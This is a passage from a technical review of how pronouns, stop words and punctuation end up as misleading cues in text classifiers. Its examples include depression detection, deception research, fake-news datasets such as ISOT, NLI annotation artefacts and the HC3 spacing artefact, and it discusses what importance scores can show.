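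Many of the 21 results came from unpublished work, and these were no weaker than the published ones, which is reassuring because journals tend to prefer positive findings. There is less support for another popular idea, that use of "I" is linked to narcissism. Berry-Blunt, Holtzman and colleagues report in *The story of “I” tracking* that small early studies found a link, but the correlation in large samples is near zero.

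*Depression, Negative Emotionality, and Self-Referential Language* (Tackman, Sbarra and colleagues, 2019) is the largest test of the link with depression. It pooled data on 4,754 people from six laboratories and used an analysis plan fixed in advance. The correlation was 0.10, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.13. It held for "I" and "me" but not for "my". The researchers think "my" may shift attention from the self to another person or thing (Blue, 2018, *Frequent 'I-Talk' May Signal Proneness to Emotional Distress*). A classifier that counts all three words as one category therefore mixes two useful cues with one that adds mostly noise.

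Tackman and colleagues also asked whether the pronoun is a sign of depression in particular. Negative emotionality is a general tendency to become upset, whether the feeling is sadness, anxiety or anger. When they controlled for it, the correlation between depression and "I" became substantially smaller. When they controlled for depression instead, the correlation between negative emotionality and "I" held up. The usual way to calculate what remains is the partial correlation. For depression *D*, pronoun use *I* and negative emotionality *N*, it is

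r(DI·N) = [ r(DI) − r(DN) × r(NI) ] / √[ (1 − r(DN)²)(1 − r(NI)²) ]

Suppose that use of "I" correlates at 0.10 with depression and at 0.12 with negative emotionality, and that the two traits correlate at 0.70 with each other (the last two numbers are invented). Controlling for the other trait, the correlation with "I" falls to 0.02 for depression but only to 0.07 for negative emotionality. A difference of 0.02 between the original correlations is therefore enough to determine which one largely disappears. Tackman and colleagues conclude that "I" is better understood as a marker of general distress.

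How much genuine information the pronoun carries therefore depends on whom depressed writers are being compared with. It is a faint but genuine sign that a writer is distressed, though it may tell a classifier almost nothing about whether that writer is depressed or anxious.

### The subject matters more than the symptom

Tackman and colleagues found no link between depression and the use of "I" in impersonal tasks, such as describing a picture. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives* (Tuck, Zhu and Thompson, 2026) has since tested the effect of topic by experiment. It randomly assigned 457 American students to write for three minutes about either their saddest or their happiest experience, with matching music. Depression scores correlated at 0.15 with first-person singular pronouns among those who wrote about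 sad experiences, and at −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, among those who wrote about happy ones. The difference between the two groups only just reached significance (p = 0.037), so the experiment needs repeating.

Their averages show a much smaller effect for depression than for the subject of the story. First-person singular pronouns made up 10.5% of words in the sad stories and 8.3% in the happy ones, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. Within the sad stories, a student whose depression score was one standard deviation higher used about 0.6 points more, which is less than one additional "I" or "me" in an average story of 120 words. For a classifier given both kinds of story without labels for sad and happy, the pronoun rate would be a better indicator of the assignment than of the student's depression.

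Other recent replications also indicate that the setting matters, though their results are less clear. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms*, also asked for good and bad memories. Students with symptoms used more first-person singular pronouns than those without, but only in the bad memories. DeLap, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Self-Focus, Depression, and Life Stress in Adolescents*, analysed recorded interviews with 241 teenagers about stress in their lives. Use of these pronouns was associated with depression as the teenagers reported it but not as interviewers rated it. The association with self-reported depression disappeared in most of the checks, some of which controlled for stress. Teenagers with more troubles presumably talked more about themselves.

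Whether people speak or type their thoughts might matter too. *Fabla*, a study of a smartphone method for collecting spoken diaries, reports a correlation of 0.31 between depression and first-person pronouns in the spoken entries of 73 people, and no significant correlation in typed entries. But the confidence interval for the spoken result runs from 0.08 to 0.50, and the result was not significant after correction for the 36 comparisons in the analysis. The study also found no significant difference between speech and typing for pronouns, though it did for negative emotion words. The spoken result is compatible with the much lower figure from the large samples.

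Pronoun counts can measure different things in different languages. *Affective language and transdiagnostic symptom burden in clinically referred adolescents*, a Turkish study from 2026, finds no relationship between first-person singular words and depression scores. Turkish usually marks the speaker on the verb, as in "geliyorum" ("I am coming"), and speakers add a separate word for "I" mainly for emphasis or contrast. A low count of such words in a Turkish text therefore doesn't mean that the writer seldom refers to themselves, and there is no reason to expect a classifier trained on English to work on Turkish.

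### Lies with fewer "I"s, and lies with more

In deception research, one cue to lying, the use of "I", has changed direction. In *Lying Words* (2003), Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues predicted that liars would say "I" less, because using it means taking ownership of a statement and liars may want to distance themselves from what they say. They ran five studies with 287 students. In three, students gave both their true opinion on abortion and the opposite one, on video, at a keyboard or by hand. In the fourth, they described people they liked and disliked, once truthfully and once as if their feelings were reversed. In the fifth, half of the students took a dollar from a book and then denied it to an interrogator, while the other half truthfully denied taking one.

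The researchers ran the 568 texts through Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that gives the percentage of words in each of several dozen categories. They kept 29 categories and left out those that reflected subject matter. Then they built a statistical profile of lying from four of the studies and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each study. The profile classified 61% of texts correctly overall and 67% when the topic was constant. Liars used fewer first-person singular pronouns, as predicted, and referred less to other people.

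Before making any comparison, Newman and colleagues converted each percentage into its distance from its study's average, because people use "I" at a different rate when talking about abortion than when talking about friends. This let them find a difference between liars and truth-tellers despite a larger difference between settings. Someone with a single email from an unfamiliar setting cannot do this, because they have no average to compare it with.

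Eight years later, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) found the opposite for "I" in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*. They collected 400 favourable reviews of 20 Chicago hotels from the travel site TripAdvisor, which they assumed were truthful. They then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, a dollar per review to write 400 fake ones. The workers had to imagine that they were in the hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a convincing review written as if by a guest. A classifier told the two sets apart with almost 90% accuracy, and the first-person singular was among the strongest signs of a fake.

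Ott and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the fakers stressed their own presence to seem credible. Someone faking a hotel review must above all persuade readers that they stayed there, and writing "I stayed here with my husband" is an easy way to do it. Real guests can describe the bathroom or the walk to the station instead. A student lying about their opinion on abortion doesn't have to prove they were anywhere, so they can keep to general statements. If Ott and colleagues are right, pronoun use depends on what a lie has to accomplish, and there is no reason to expect all lies to shift it in the same direction.

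The difference in pronoun use may also come from who wrote the hotel reviews rather than from lying. In four of Newman and colleagues' five studies, the same people lied and told the truth, but in the hotel data, travellers wrote the truthful reviews and paid workers wrote the fake ones, for different reasons and on different websites. If Mechanical Turk workers say "I" more often than TripAdvisor members do in any kind of review, the word would mark fakes in this dataset even if lying had no effect on it. To settle the question, researchers could pay the same workers for honest reviews of hotels where they have stayed and compare these with their fakes. Without that comparison, the 90% accuracy measures how well a program can separate the two sets of reviews, not how well it can detect a lie.

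Studies of other lies mostly agree with Newman and colleagues about first-person pronouns. *On lying and being lied to*, which examined 242 transcripts of typed conversations, reports fewer self-oriented pronouns in lies, but more pronouns that refer to others, where Newman and colleagues had found fewer. *Are computers effective lie detectors?*, by Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, combined 44 studies that had used software to find 79 cues, and reports that liars distanced themselves more from events than truth-tellers did. Distancing involves more than avoiding "I", so this result supports the general idea better than it supports any fixed rule about pronouns. An analyst who knows only that "I" has a large coefficient in a lie detector cannot use this research to predict the coefficient's sign without knowing what the lies are about.

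### Gender and the kind of text

In *Gender, Genre, and Writing Style in Formal Written Texts* (2003), Argamon, Koppel and colleagues compared 604 documents from the British National Corpus, a large collection of modern British English. Each genre had equal numbers of documents by men and women. The women used more pronouns, while the men used more words that specify nouns, such as "the" and "a". A website called the Gender Genie later used such words to guess whether a man or a woman had written the text that visitors pasted in.

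In *Gender and Genre Variation in Weblogs*, Herring and Paolillo (2006) looked for the Gender Genie's words in two kinds of blog entry, diaries and commentary. Their sample balanced men and women in both, so they could separate the effect of gender from that of genre. Diaries contained more of the supposedly female words and commentary more of the supposedly male ones, whatever the writer's gender. The Gender Genie would therefore have classified male diarists as female and female commentators as male.

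Herring and Paolillo's result doesn't refute the earlier study, which also balanced its genres and still found a difference. The two studies used different kinds of text, and a modest sample of blog entries could miss a small effect. But a label such as "fiction" or "science" covers many topics, and men and women may have written about different ones. Their result makes that the first explanation to check for the earlier difference.

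Pennebaker and King (1999) found that women used first-person singular pronouns more than men in personal essays, but Mulac and Lundell (1994) found that women used them less than men when describing neutral pictures. This reversal suggests that the use of "I" depends on the assignment and does not simply express the writer's gender.

A classifier can also confuse gender with distress. In data from a German chat counselling service for young people, *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service* (2024) links first-person singular pronouns to psychiatric symptoms, and also finds these pronouns more often in messages from female users than from male users. Depression is more common among women than men in many samples. "I" could therefore help a classifier detect depressed writers partly by helping it identify women, unless the depressed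 and non-depressed groups in its data have the same gender balance.

### How accurate could a classifier be with such a cue?

It helps to translate these correlations into the accuracy that people usually quote for classifiers. Suppose that half of a group counts as depressed, namely those with above-average scores, and that a program predicts depression for everyone who uses "I" more than average. If both measures follow the usual bell curve, the program will be right in a proportion of cases equal to

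1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where the arcsine is in radians. Guessing gives 50%. The results above translate as follows:

| Result | Correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tackman and colleagues | 0.10 | 53% |
| Edwards and Holtzman | 0.13 | 54% |
| Tuck and colleagues, sad memories | 0.15 | 55% |
| *Fabla*, spoken diaries | 0.31 | 60% |

Short texts can make a cue look weaker than it is. A person who uses "I" at a steady rate of 10.5% will still use it more in some 120-word stories than in others by chance. If words occurred independently, chance would account for about half of the variation in the use of "I" among the sad stories in Tuck and colleagues' experiment. If each student had written an unlimited amount about sad memories, that chance variation would disappear, but the correlation would rise only from 0.15 to about 0.22 and the accuracy from 55% to 57%, so the cue would still be weak.

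A classifier can also combine cues. To reach 90% by this formula, it would need about 90 independent cues, each as strong as the pronoun in Tackman and colleagues' data. Real cues overlap, though. For example, people who say "I" a lot when distressed also tend to use negative words, so the second cue partly repeats the first.

High accuracy from a function word isn't suspicious in itself. In a simple Poisson version of the *Federalist* analysis, using the rates that Mosteller and Wallace give, a rule that attributes a 2,000-word essay to Hamilton if it contains "upon" at least twice would be right about 97% of the time. Their data are less regular than the Poisson distribution assumes, so the true figure is probably lower, but high accuracy is believable because Hamilton used the word 18 times as often as Madison. Research on depression has found no difference close to that size. If a program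 is reported to recognize depressed writers with 90% accuracy and "I" is its most important feature, the known effect of depression on "I" can explain only a few percentage points above chance. The rest must come from other cues or from some difference in how the two groups of texts were collected, for instance if one group wrote in a support forum and the other wrote about films.

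## How does building a dataset tie small words and punctuation to the label?

Dataset builders decide where to get texts, which ones to include, who will write any new ones, and how to store them. Each decision can give two classes different rates of pronouns or commas, even if the label doesn't affect how anyone writes.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose that pronouns make up 12% of the words in diaries and 4% of the words in news reports, whichever class a text belongs to. Class A is 80% diaries and 20% news, while class B is 20% diaries and 80% news. The average pronoun rates are then

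class A: 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 4% = 10.4%

class B: 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 4% = 5.6%

Class A's pronoun rate is almost twice class B's, although class makes no difference within either genre. The gap is the difference between the classes in their share of diaries times the difference between the genres in pronoun rate, or 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 percentage points. A much milder imbalance could still hide a real effect. If diaries made up 55% of one class and 45% of the other, the gap would be 0.8 points, which is more than the 0.6-point difference associated with one standard deviation of depression in the sad stories in Tuck and colleagues' study.

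### Why a random test set misses the problem

A test set drawn at random from the same collection has the same mix of genres. In the example, about 80% of class A's test texts and 20% of class B's will be diaries. If the classes are equally large, a classifier that has only learned to call diaries A and news B will get 80% of the test texts right. It would get 50% right in a new collection where both classes had the same share of diaries, and 20% if the original shares were reversed.

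Collecting more texts in the same proportions or repeating the random split only makes the 80% estimate more precise. An analyst who knows the genre of each text can compare the two classes among diaries alone, where both have a pronoun rate of 12%. But many datasets don't record genre.

Such differences show up easily in small words because these words are so frequent. A 200-word diary entry in the example contains about 24 pronouns, and a 200-word news report about eight. If words occurred independently, labelling every text with at least 15 pronouns a diary entry would be right about 98% of the time. A content word that makes up 0.2% of the words in diaries and never appears in news would be missing from two thirds of the 200-word diary entries, so a classifier would need many such words to match the pronouns. Real pronoun rates vary more than this from writer to writer, but frequent words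 still have an advantage, as do common punctuation marks.

### One outlet for each class

The simplest way to collect examples of two classes is to take each from a different source. ISOT, a popular dataset for detecting fake news, contains 21,417 real and 23,481 fake articles, mostly from 2016 and 2017. All the real articles come from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones come from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. Researchers still use the dataset, for instance in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (2026).

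Reuters articles usually open with the name of a city followed by "(Reuters)". Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found "(Reuters)" in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. *FakeSwarm* (2023) had already reported that texts beginning with "Reuters" were always real, and removed the source information to make the dataset "as objective and unbiased as possible".

Removing the tag makes little difference. Verma measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of articles called fake that are fake) with recall (the share of fake articles that the classifier catches). A perfect score is 1. A logistic regression on the words of the articles scored 0.9935 before any clean-up. Verma then removed the agency's name and thousands of duplicate articles, and the score fell only to 0.9814. Even after he deleted the 1,000 words with the largest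 coefficients, it was 0.926. Those words included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of agency reports, and "video", "featured" and "getty", which come from the captions and picture credits of websites. The classes differ in their whole style, so deleting a few words can't remove the difference.

The experiment provides less evidence about function words and punctuation, because Verma's linear models ignore all punctuation and most versions also leave out stop words. Putting the stop words back raised F1 only from 0.981 to 0.983. Stop word use may still differ a lot between Reuters and the other websites, but the remaining words are already enough to classify almost every case correctly. A classifier given only stop words and punctuation might also do well, since agency reporters presumably rarely use "you" or exclamation marks.

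Verma also trained DistilBERT, a small neural language model that did receive punctuation and capital letters, and tested both kinds of classifier on topics absent from the training data. The real articles covered American politics in the training set and world news in the test set. The fake articles in the two sets also came from different subject categories.

| Test articles | F1, best linear model | F1, DistilBERT |
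|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| New topics | 0.807 | 0.259 |
| New topics, share of fake articles as in the random sample | 0.943 | 0.689 |

DistilBERT did better than the linear model on the random sample but much worse on new topics, where it labelled almost everything fake. Part of the drop is because only 12% of the articles in the new-topics test were fake, so false alarms lower F1 more. The last row corrects for this, and DistilBERT still does far worse. The real articles in the test also all came from Reuters, so a model that had learned only Reuters' house style should still have worked. DistilBERT had evidently learned a good deal about topics as well.

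Validation didn't reveal the problem. The same DistilBERT had scored 0.9995 on articles that Verma held back from the training topics to choose between versions of the model. Testing on later articles didn't reveal the problem either, because the outlets kept their styles over the period.

Verma tested the classifiers on LIAR, a separate collection of short political statements rated by fact-checkers, and none did better than labelling every statement "real". The area under the ROC curve was between 0.54 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Because LIAR differs in the length and type of text as well as the source, the test can't show how much each difference contributed to the poor results. Still, the results give no sign that the classifiers had learned anything general about truth.

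No publisher in ISOT has both real and fake articles, so no training method can determine from these articles alone whether the label depends on truth or on the outlet. The same problem affects collections that label whole outlets instead of single articles, and filters for malicious prompts if their developers combine datasets that each contain only one class.

### Finding depressed people by what they post

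Researchers who want to detect depression from social media rarely have access to medical records, so they often search for people who mention a diagnosis and then choose other users for comparison. *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025) describes how this was done for RSDD, a dataset of Reddit users. The compilers looked for statements such as "I was diagnosed with depression", downloaded each person's posting history, and selected comparison users with similar activity levels from forums unrelated to mental health.

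The search phrase contains "I", so if the post with the disclosure stays in the data, every person in the depressed group has used the pronoun at least once by design. Deleting that post only partly solves the problem, because people who announce a diagnosis in public may be more inclined to write about themselves in general. Part of the gap in the use of "I" would then come from willingness to disclose rather than from depression.

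*Then and Now* (Harrigian and Dredze, 2022) found signs of such a difference in a widely used Twitter dataset from 2015. The dataset's compilers searched for disclosures of depression, had experts check them, and matched the comparison group on estimated age and gender. The depressed group still stood out for discussing sex, drugs and family conflict in public. Harrigian and Dredze conclude that this essentially turns depression detection into topic classification. They recommend separating the task of recognizing people who have depression from the task of recognizing people who have it and say so.

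They also followed the same accounts over later years. An annotator looked at up to 30 tweets per person, the ones that most influenced a classifier's prediction of depression. In the depressed group, 76% of people showed at least some evidence of the condition in 2012–2015, but only 39% did in 2018–2021. Yet the area under the ROC curve fell only from 0.71 to 0.68 for classifiers trained and tested within each period. One would expect a much larger drop if the classifiers had relied mainly on symptoms, so they may have depended partly on stable traits of people who disclose a diagnosis. There could also be other explanations, since annotators often disagreed about what counted as evidence, and 30 tweets may have missed some of it.

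The choice of comparison group matters just as much. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (Nguyen, Yates and colleagues, 2022) used three Reddit datasets. In RSDD and eRisk, depressed users were identified through self-reports. In the third, TRT, the depressed users are members of the support forum r/depression, and the comparison group comes from r/AskReddit, a forum for open-ended questions. The researchers trained a classifier based on the language model BERT on each dataset and tested it on all three. The table gives the area under the ROC curve.

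| Training data | Tested on TRT | Tested on RSDD | Tested on eRisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRT | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| RSDD | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| eRisk | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

The classifier trained on TRT had the best result on its own data and the worst result elsewhere. It reached only 0.66 on RSDD users, while the classifier trained on eRisk reached 0.81 on the same users, so the difficulty of RSDD alone doesn't explain the low score. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that taking TRT's comparison group from r/AskReddit let the classifier rely on differences in topic or style between the two forums.

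A second type of classifier supports their suspicion. Its only inputs were scores for nine symptoms from a standard medical questionnaire, such as poor sleep and low mood, so it could make little direct use of a forum's style. Trained on TRT, it did slightly worse than BERT on TRT, at 0.92, but clearly better on RSDD, at 0.78. The experiment doesn't show which stylistic cues BERT had used, and pronouns are only one candidate.

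In the same study, pronouns were also a genuine cue. To train a program to recognize symptoms, Nguyen and colleagues needed posts by people who had the symptoms themselves, such as "I can't sleep" rather than "She can't sleep". They made some negative examples by replacing "I" with "she" in positive ones. Leaving these examples out of the training data lowered F1 on hand-labelled posts by about 0.06. The pronoun helps determine whether the writer has the symptom, though its overall rate may reflect little more than where the writer posts.

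One remedy is to change which posts go into the training data. Liu, Biester and Mihalcea (2023), in *Improving Mental Health Classifier Generalization with Pre-diagnosis Data*, trained classifiers only on what people had posted before their diagnosis, when they had less reason to discuss it. Many types of classifier improved when tested on people whose depression status came from a survey. This is good evidence that classifiers trained on ordinary self-report data learn to look for talk about mental health. It also fits the finding of Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, that depression classifiers performed substantially worse when moved from one platform to another.

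The amount of text can also differ between the classes. *WPG-MoE* (2026), a recent study of depression detection, lists the numbers of users and posts in three current datasets. These give averages of 161 posts per depressed user and 550 per comparison user in an English Twitter dataset. In eRisk25, a newer version of eRisk, depressed users have more posts, 690 against 432. In SWDD, a Chinese dataset, the averages are almost equal, at 173 and 172. A classifier that used the total number of commas or "I"s could learn from the Twitter data that few commas indicate depression, and from eRisk25 that many do, a mistake that using rates would avoid.

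### Sentences written to order

Crowdworkers who write natural language inference data see one sentence, the premise, and write three new sentences, called hypotheses, one for each label. If the premise is "A man is sleeping on a bench", adding "not" is a quick way to contradict it, while replacing "a man" with "a person" gives a sentence that follows from it without any negation.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured how well such habits predict the label. They trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It chose the correct label out of three for about 67% of hypotheses in SNLI, the Stanford dataset, and for 53% in MultiNLI, a similar collection. Always choosing the most common label in SNLI would be correct 34.3% of the time, according to Lertvittayakumjorn, Choshen and colleagues (2021),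 in *GrASP*.

Hiding the premise separates the proper use of "not", which is to contradict the premise, from its use as a clue to the label. Without a premise, "not" has nothing to contradict, so whatever the classifier gets right beyond the baseline must come from regularities in how hypotheses with different labels are worded. Gururangan and colleagues report that negation is strongly associated with one of the labels. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the top cues to contradiction for a model that sees only hypotheses are "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". The model's average confidence is 0.84 for contradictions, compared with 0.62 for neutral hypotheses and 0.58 for those that follow from the premise.

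The MultiNLI training set used in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) has 206,175 examples. Only 1,521 of them (0.7%) have a hypothesis that follows from the premise and contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". A classifier that treats these words as proof of contradiction would get these counterexamples wrong, but they are too few to lower its overall accuracy much.

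Doctors share this habit with hurried crowdworkers. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, studied a dataset in which doctors wrote hypotheses for premises from clinical notes. The doctors produced contradictions by negating the premise or by stating that the patient was in good health. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, the three words most closely tied to contradiction were all negations when lay people wrote the hypotheses, but only one was when experts did. Three words are weak evidence, but the researchers attribute the difference to how they collected the experts' sentences. That would explain why medical expertise alone didn't prevent the problem in the clinical data.

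Having language models write the hypotheses doesn't remove the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports the same test on hypotheses from three language models, and classifiers again predicted the labels without the premises. A classifier trained on one model's hypotheses also did much better on the other models' hypotheses than on SNLI. The models may therefore share some habits that mixing their output would not cancel out.

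### A few authors and topics

Even in a large dataset, much of one class can come from a few people or subjects. The 20 Newsgroups dataset contains posts from online discussion groups, which classifiers sort by group. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used a program to find patterns that separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and religion in general. They read 133 patterns and judged 40 irrelevant to the subject, including the names "keith" and "mozumder" and the character ">" closely followed by "#". In these groups, ">" usually marks a line quoted from someone else's message, so it can reflect how people in one group reply to each other.

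The researchers deleted every training post that matched an irrelevant pattern and compared the resulting classifier with one trained on an equally large sample of the original posts. Accuracy fell from 81.0% to 80.0% on other posts from the same groups but rose from 67.4% to 72.5% on a separate dataset about religion. Testing only on the same groups would therefore have shown no benefit from the deletion. The exact gain is uncertain because results varied by several points between training runs. The deletion also removed names, generic words and punctuation together, so it is unclear how much the punctuation contributed.

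A random split usually puts posts by the same person in both the training and the test set, so a classifier can raise its test score by learning that person's habits. Datasets of abusive messages have this problem whenever their compilers find most of the abuse through a few accounts or heated subjects. If one prolific abuser never uses commas, the lack of commas will look like a sign of abuse.

Automatic posts can have the same effect. In the Twitter data on depression, Harrigian and Dredze found an unusual number of daily horoscopes in the comparison group. The depressed group contained many fan accounts for singers such as Harry Styles and Demi Lovato, and many tweets reporting account statistics such as new followers. Horoscopes often address readers as "you", so a classifier trained on these tweets could count "you" as evidence against depression because some users had subscribed to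 a horoscope service. Software that posts the same sentence every day also repeats its punctuation.

### A space before the full stop

Differences can arise even after the texts have been written and chosen. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) introduced HC3, a dataset of human and ChatGPT answers to nearly 40,000 questions. *Multiscale Positive-Unlabeled Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (2023) points out that many of the human answers in the English part of HC3 have a space before punctuation marks, as in "Same thing for best sellers .", while ChatGPT's answers don't. People rarely type this way, so the most likely explanation is that software split the human answers into words and punctuation marks, then rejoined them with spaces.

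A language model's tokenizer can treat a full stop after a space as a different token from one that directly follows a word, though a reader might not notice the space. In the tokenizer the researchers used, the full stop with a space before it is token 479. They tried a rule that labels a sentence human if it contains token 479 and machine-written otherwise. The rule's F1 score was 82.12% on single sentences. If ChatGPT's sentences never contained the token, that score would mean about 70% of the human sentences did. Most answers have several sentences, so a classifier that reads whole answers would have even more chances to find the token.

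The rule depends on the extra spaces, not on how people or ChatGPT punctuate. Deleting those spaces would stop the rule working but leave every word and full stop in place. The researchers recommend deleting them and offer a small program to do it. This artefact is easier to remove than Reuters' house style in ISOT because it has a single known cause and an obvious correct form.

Other kinds of processing could leave similar traces. If one class comes from web pages with curly quotation marks and the other from files with straight ones, the shape of a quotation mark will reveal the class. Cleaning only one class can also create a difference, for example when a researcher strips line breaks and bullet points from human essays but leaves them in a model's output. Verma avoided this in his study of fake news by running the same clean-up on both classes, though this doesn't remove differences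 that were already there.

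## Do trained models use these cues, and can importance scores show it?

A dataset may link commas to the label without a classifier trained on it ever using that link, for instance because other words predict the label better. Counting can establish whether a cue predicts the label. But Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, point out that we cannot determine from dataset statistics alone whether a model exploits the cue. For example, the z-statistic that Gardner and colleagues calculate for each word does not depend on which model is later trained on the data.

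### What stop words predict on their own

In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) investigated both questions for stop words. They used six datasets, each with two equally common labels, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They kept only the stop words from every text and shuffled them, so that "The film was not good and I left" might become "and not I the was". They then trained BERT on these shuffled words and tested it on other texts reduced in the same way. The table compares its accuracy with that of BERT on full texts and that of a simple counting rule.

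| Collection | BERT, full text (%) | BERT, shuffled stop words (%) | Counting rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 97.6 | 77.3 | 70.4 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 94.2 | 68.7 | 64.3 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 66.9 | 63.1 | 57.5 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 85.2 | 60.5 | 60.4 |
| SST (film reviews) | 92.4 | 60.3 | 62.4 |
| Twitter (positive or negative emotion) | 98.4 | 57.8 | 58.2 |

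Predictions from stop words alone are better than guessing on every dataset. On BoolQ, their advantage over guessing is more than three quarters of what BERT achieves with the full text, mainly because BERT's full-text performance there is so poor.

The counting rule is a likelihood ratio, the same device that Mosteller and Wallace applied to *The Federalist*. It adds up one number for each stop word *w* in the text:

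score = Σ ln( P(w) / Q(w) )

P(w) is the word's share of all stop words in the positive training texts, and Q(w) is its share in the negative ones. The rule calls a text positive if the score is above zero. A small difference in a very common word can outweigh a large difference in a rarer one. Suppose "and" makes up 10% of the stop words in positive reviews and 8% in negative ones, while "not" makes up 1% in positive reviews and 2% in negative ones. A review with two "and"s and one "not" then scores 2 × 0.22 − 0.69 = −0.25, so it counts as negative. With four "and"s it would score 0.20 and count as positive.

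Liusie and colleagues show the strength of the link in what they call a retention plot. The horizontal axis gives the fraction of test texts kept, starting with the lowest scores, and the vertical axis gives the fraction of all positive texts found among them. If stop words had nothing to do with the label, the curve would be a straight diagonal. If they separated the classes perfectly, it would stay at zero until halfway and then climb to one. If the lower half of the texts contained 36% of the positive ones, the curve would pass through 0.36 at the midpoint, and a rule that labels the lower half negative would be right 64% of the time, about what the counting rule achieves on IMDB.

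### Is "not" an irrelevant word?

Liusie and colleagues treat any such success as evidence of a spurious correlation, because stop words are mainly grammatical and a person could not judge a review from its stop words in shuffled order. Their list comes from NLTK, a Python language-processing toolkit. Stack Abuse's *Removing Stop Words from Strings in Python* prints a copy of NLTK's English list, which contains "no", "nor" and "not", negated verbs such as "isn't" and "wouldn't", and "too", "very" and "most". Another list would probably have had the same problem, since Snowball's English list also includes "no", "nor" and "not".

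Negation helps determine whether a sentence is praise or a complaint, and "too" usually introduces a fault, as in "too long". Even when the words are shuffled, several "not"s and "too"s would make a complaint somewhat more likely. Some of the 68.7% accuracy on IMDB may therefore be genuine signal. The rest could come from artefacts, such as differences between the films or the reviewers. The accuracies do not show how much each contributes, but repeating the experiment without negations and words of degree would give a good idea.

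### What BERT does when it has the full text

Liusie and colleagues tested whether a model uses stop words when it doesn't have to. They took BERT, which had already learned from a large amount of general text, trained it on full IMDB reviews, and then tested it on shuffled stop words. They did the same with a transformer of similar design that started from random weights.

| Test texts | BERT, full text (%) | BERT, stop words (%) | From scratch, full text (%) | From scratch, stop words (%) |
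|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 94.2 | 57.7 | 88.2 | 60.0 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 82.1 | 53.7 | 73.7 | 57.3 |
| Twitter | 71.2 | 50.0 | 59.1 | 50.5 |

With 25,000 IMDB test reviews, an accuracy of 57.7% is far above what chance would produce. BERT had evidently learned something from the stop words, though much less than a model trained on stop words alone, which reached 68.7%. On tweets, its accuracy was exactly that of guessing. Stop words do carry some information about emotion in tweets, since a BERT model trained on the stop words in tweets reached 57.8%, but what BERT had learned about them from IMDB didn't carry over.

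These figures are hard to apply to ordinary reviews, because shuffled stop words look like nothing in the training data and a model may treat them differently from the same words in a normal sentence. Liusie and colleagues therefore added a test that leaves the texts intact. They again sorted texts by their IMDB stop-word scores, but counted how many the model labelled positive instead of how many really were. The test is not very informative on IMDB itself, because any accurate model will produce a curve much like that of the true labels. On tweets, the model trained from scratch differed clearly from the true labels, favouring a positive label when a tweet's stop words resembled those of positive film reviews. The researchers describe BERT's bias as only mild.

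This is still a correlation, since tweets with such stop words may also share content words that influenced the model. But both tests suggest that stop words have a small influence on BERT and a larger one on a model without pretraining. So a classifier can reach 68.7% from stop words alone, while a good model trained on the same reviews hardly depends on them.

It is less clear whether newer models have the same bias. The closest evidence is from *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, in which Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted much stronger cues than any that Liusie and colleagues found. They inserted "honestly" into Yelp reviews more often as the rating rose, from never at one star to always at five. They then trained models to predict the rating and tested them on reviews with the pattern reversed. BERT's F1, averaged over the five ratings, was 0.31 lower on these reviews than on reviews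 with the original pattern. The gap was only 0.04 for Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and 0.10 for its Llama 3 with 8 billion. It was 0.56 for Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, although that gap was not statistically significant.

Stylistic cues are more relevant here, because a change of style alters pronouns, contractions and punctuation together. Zhou and colleagues had a language model rewrite short online comments in formal or casual English, so that formality correlated with the emotion label. When they reversed the correlation, F1 fell by 0.49 for BERT and by 0.31 to 0.37 for the Llama models. The Llama models, which are larger than BERT but at least two generations behind current models, still learned from this strong stylistic cue. The experiment doesn't show whether they would also learn from the faint differences in stop words in ordinary reviews.

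### Planting a cue to test the scores

Researchers usually use importance scores to find out whether a particular model uses these cues, but different scoring methods often disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a film review sentence containing "eastwood". For the same BERT classifier, one method gave this name the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and a fourth ranked it in between. Nobody can say which method is right without knowing what the classifier actually used.

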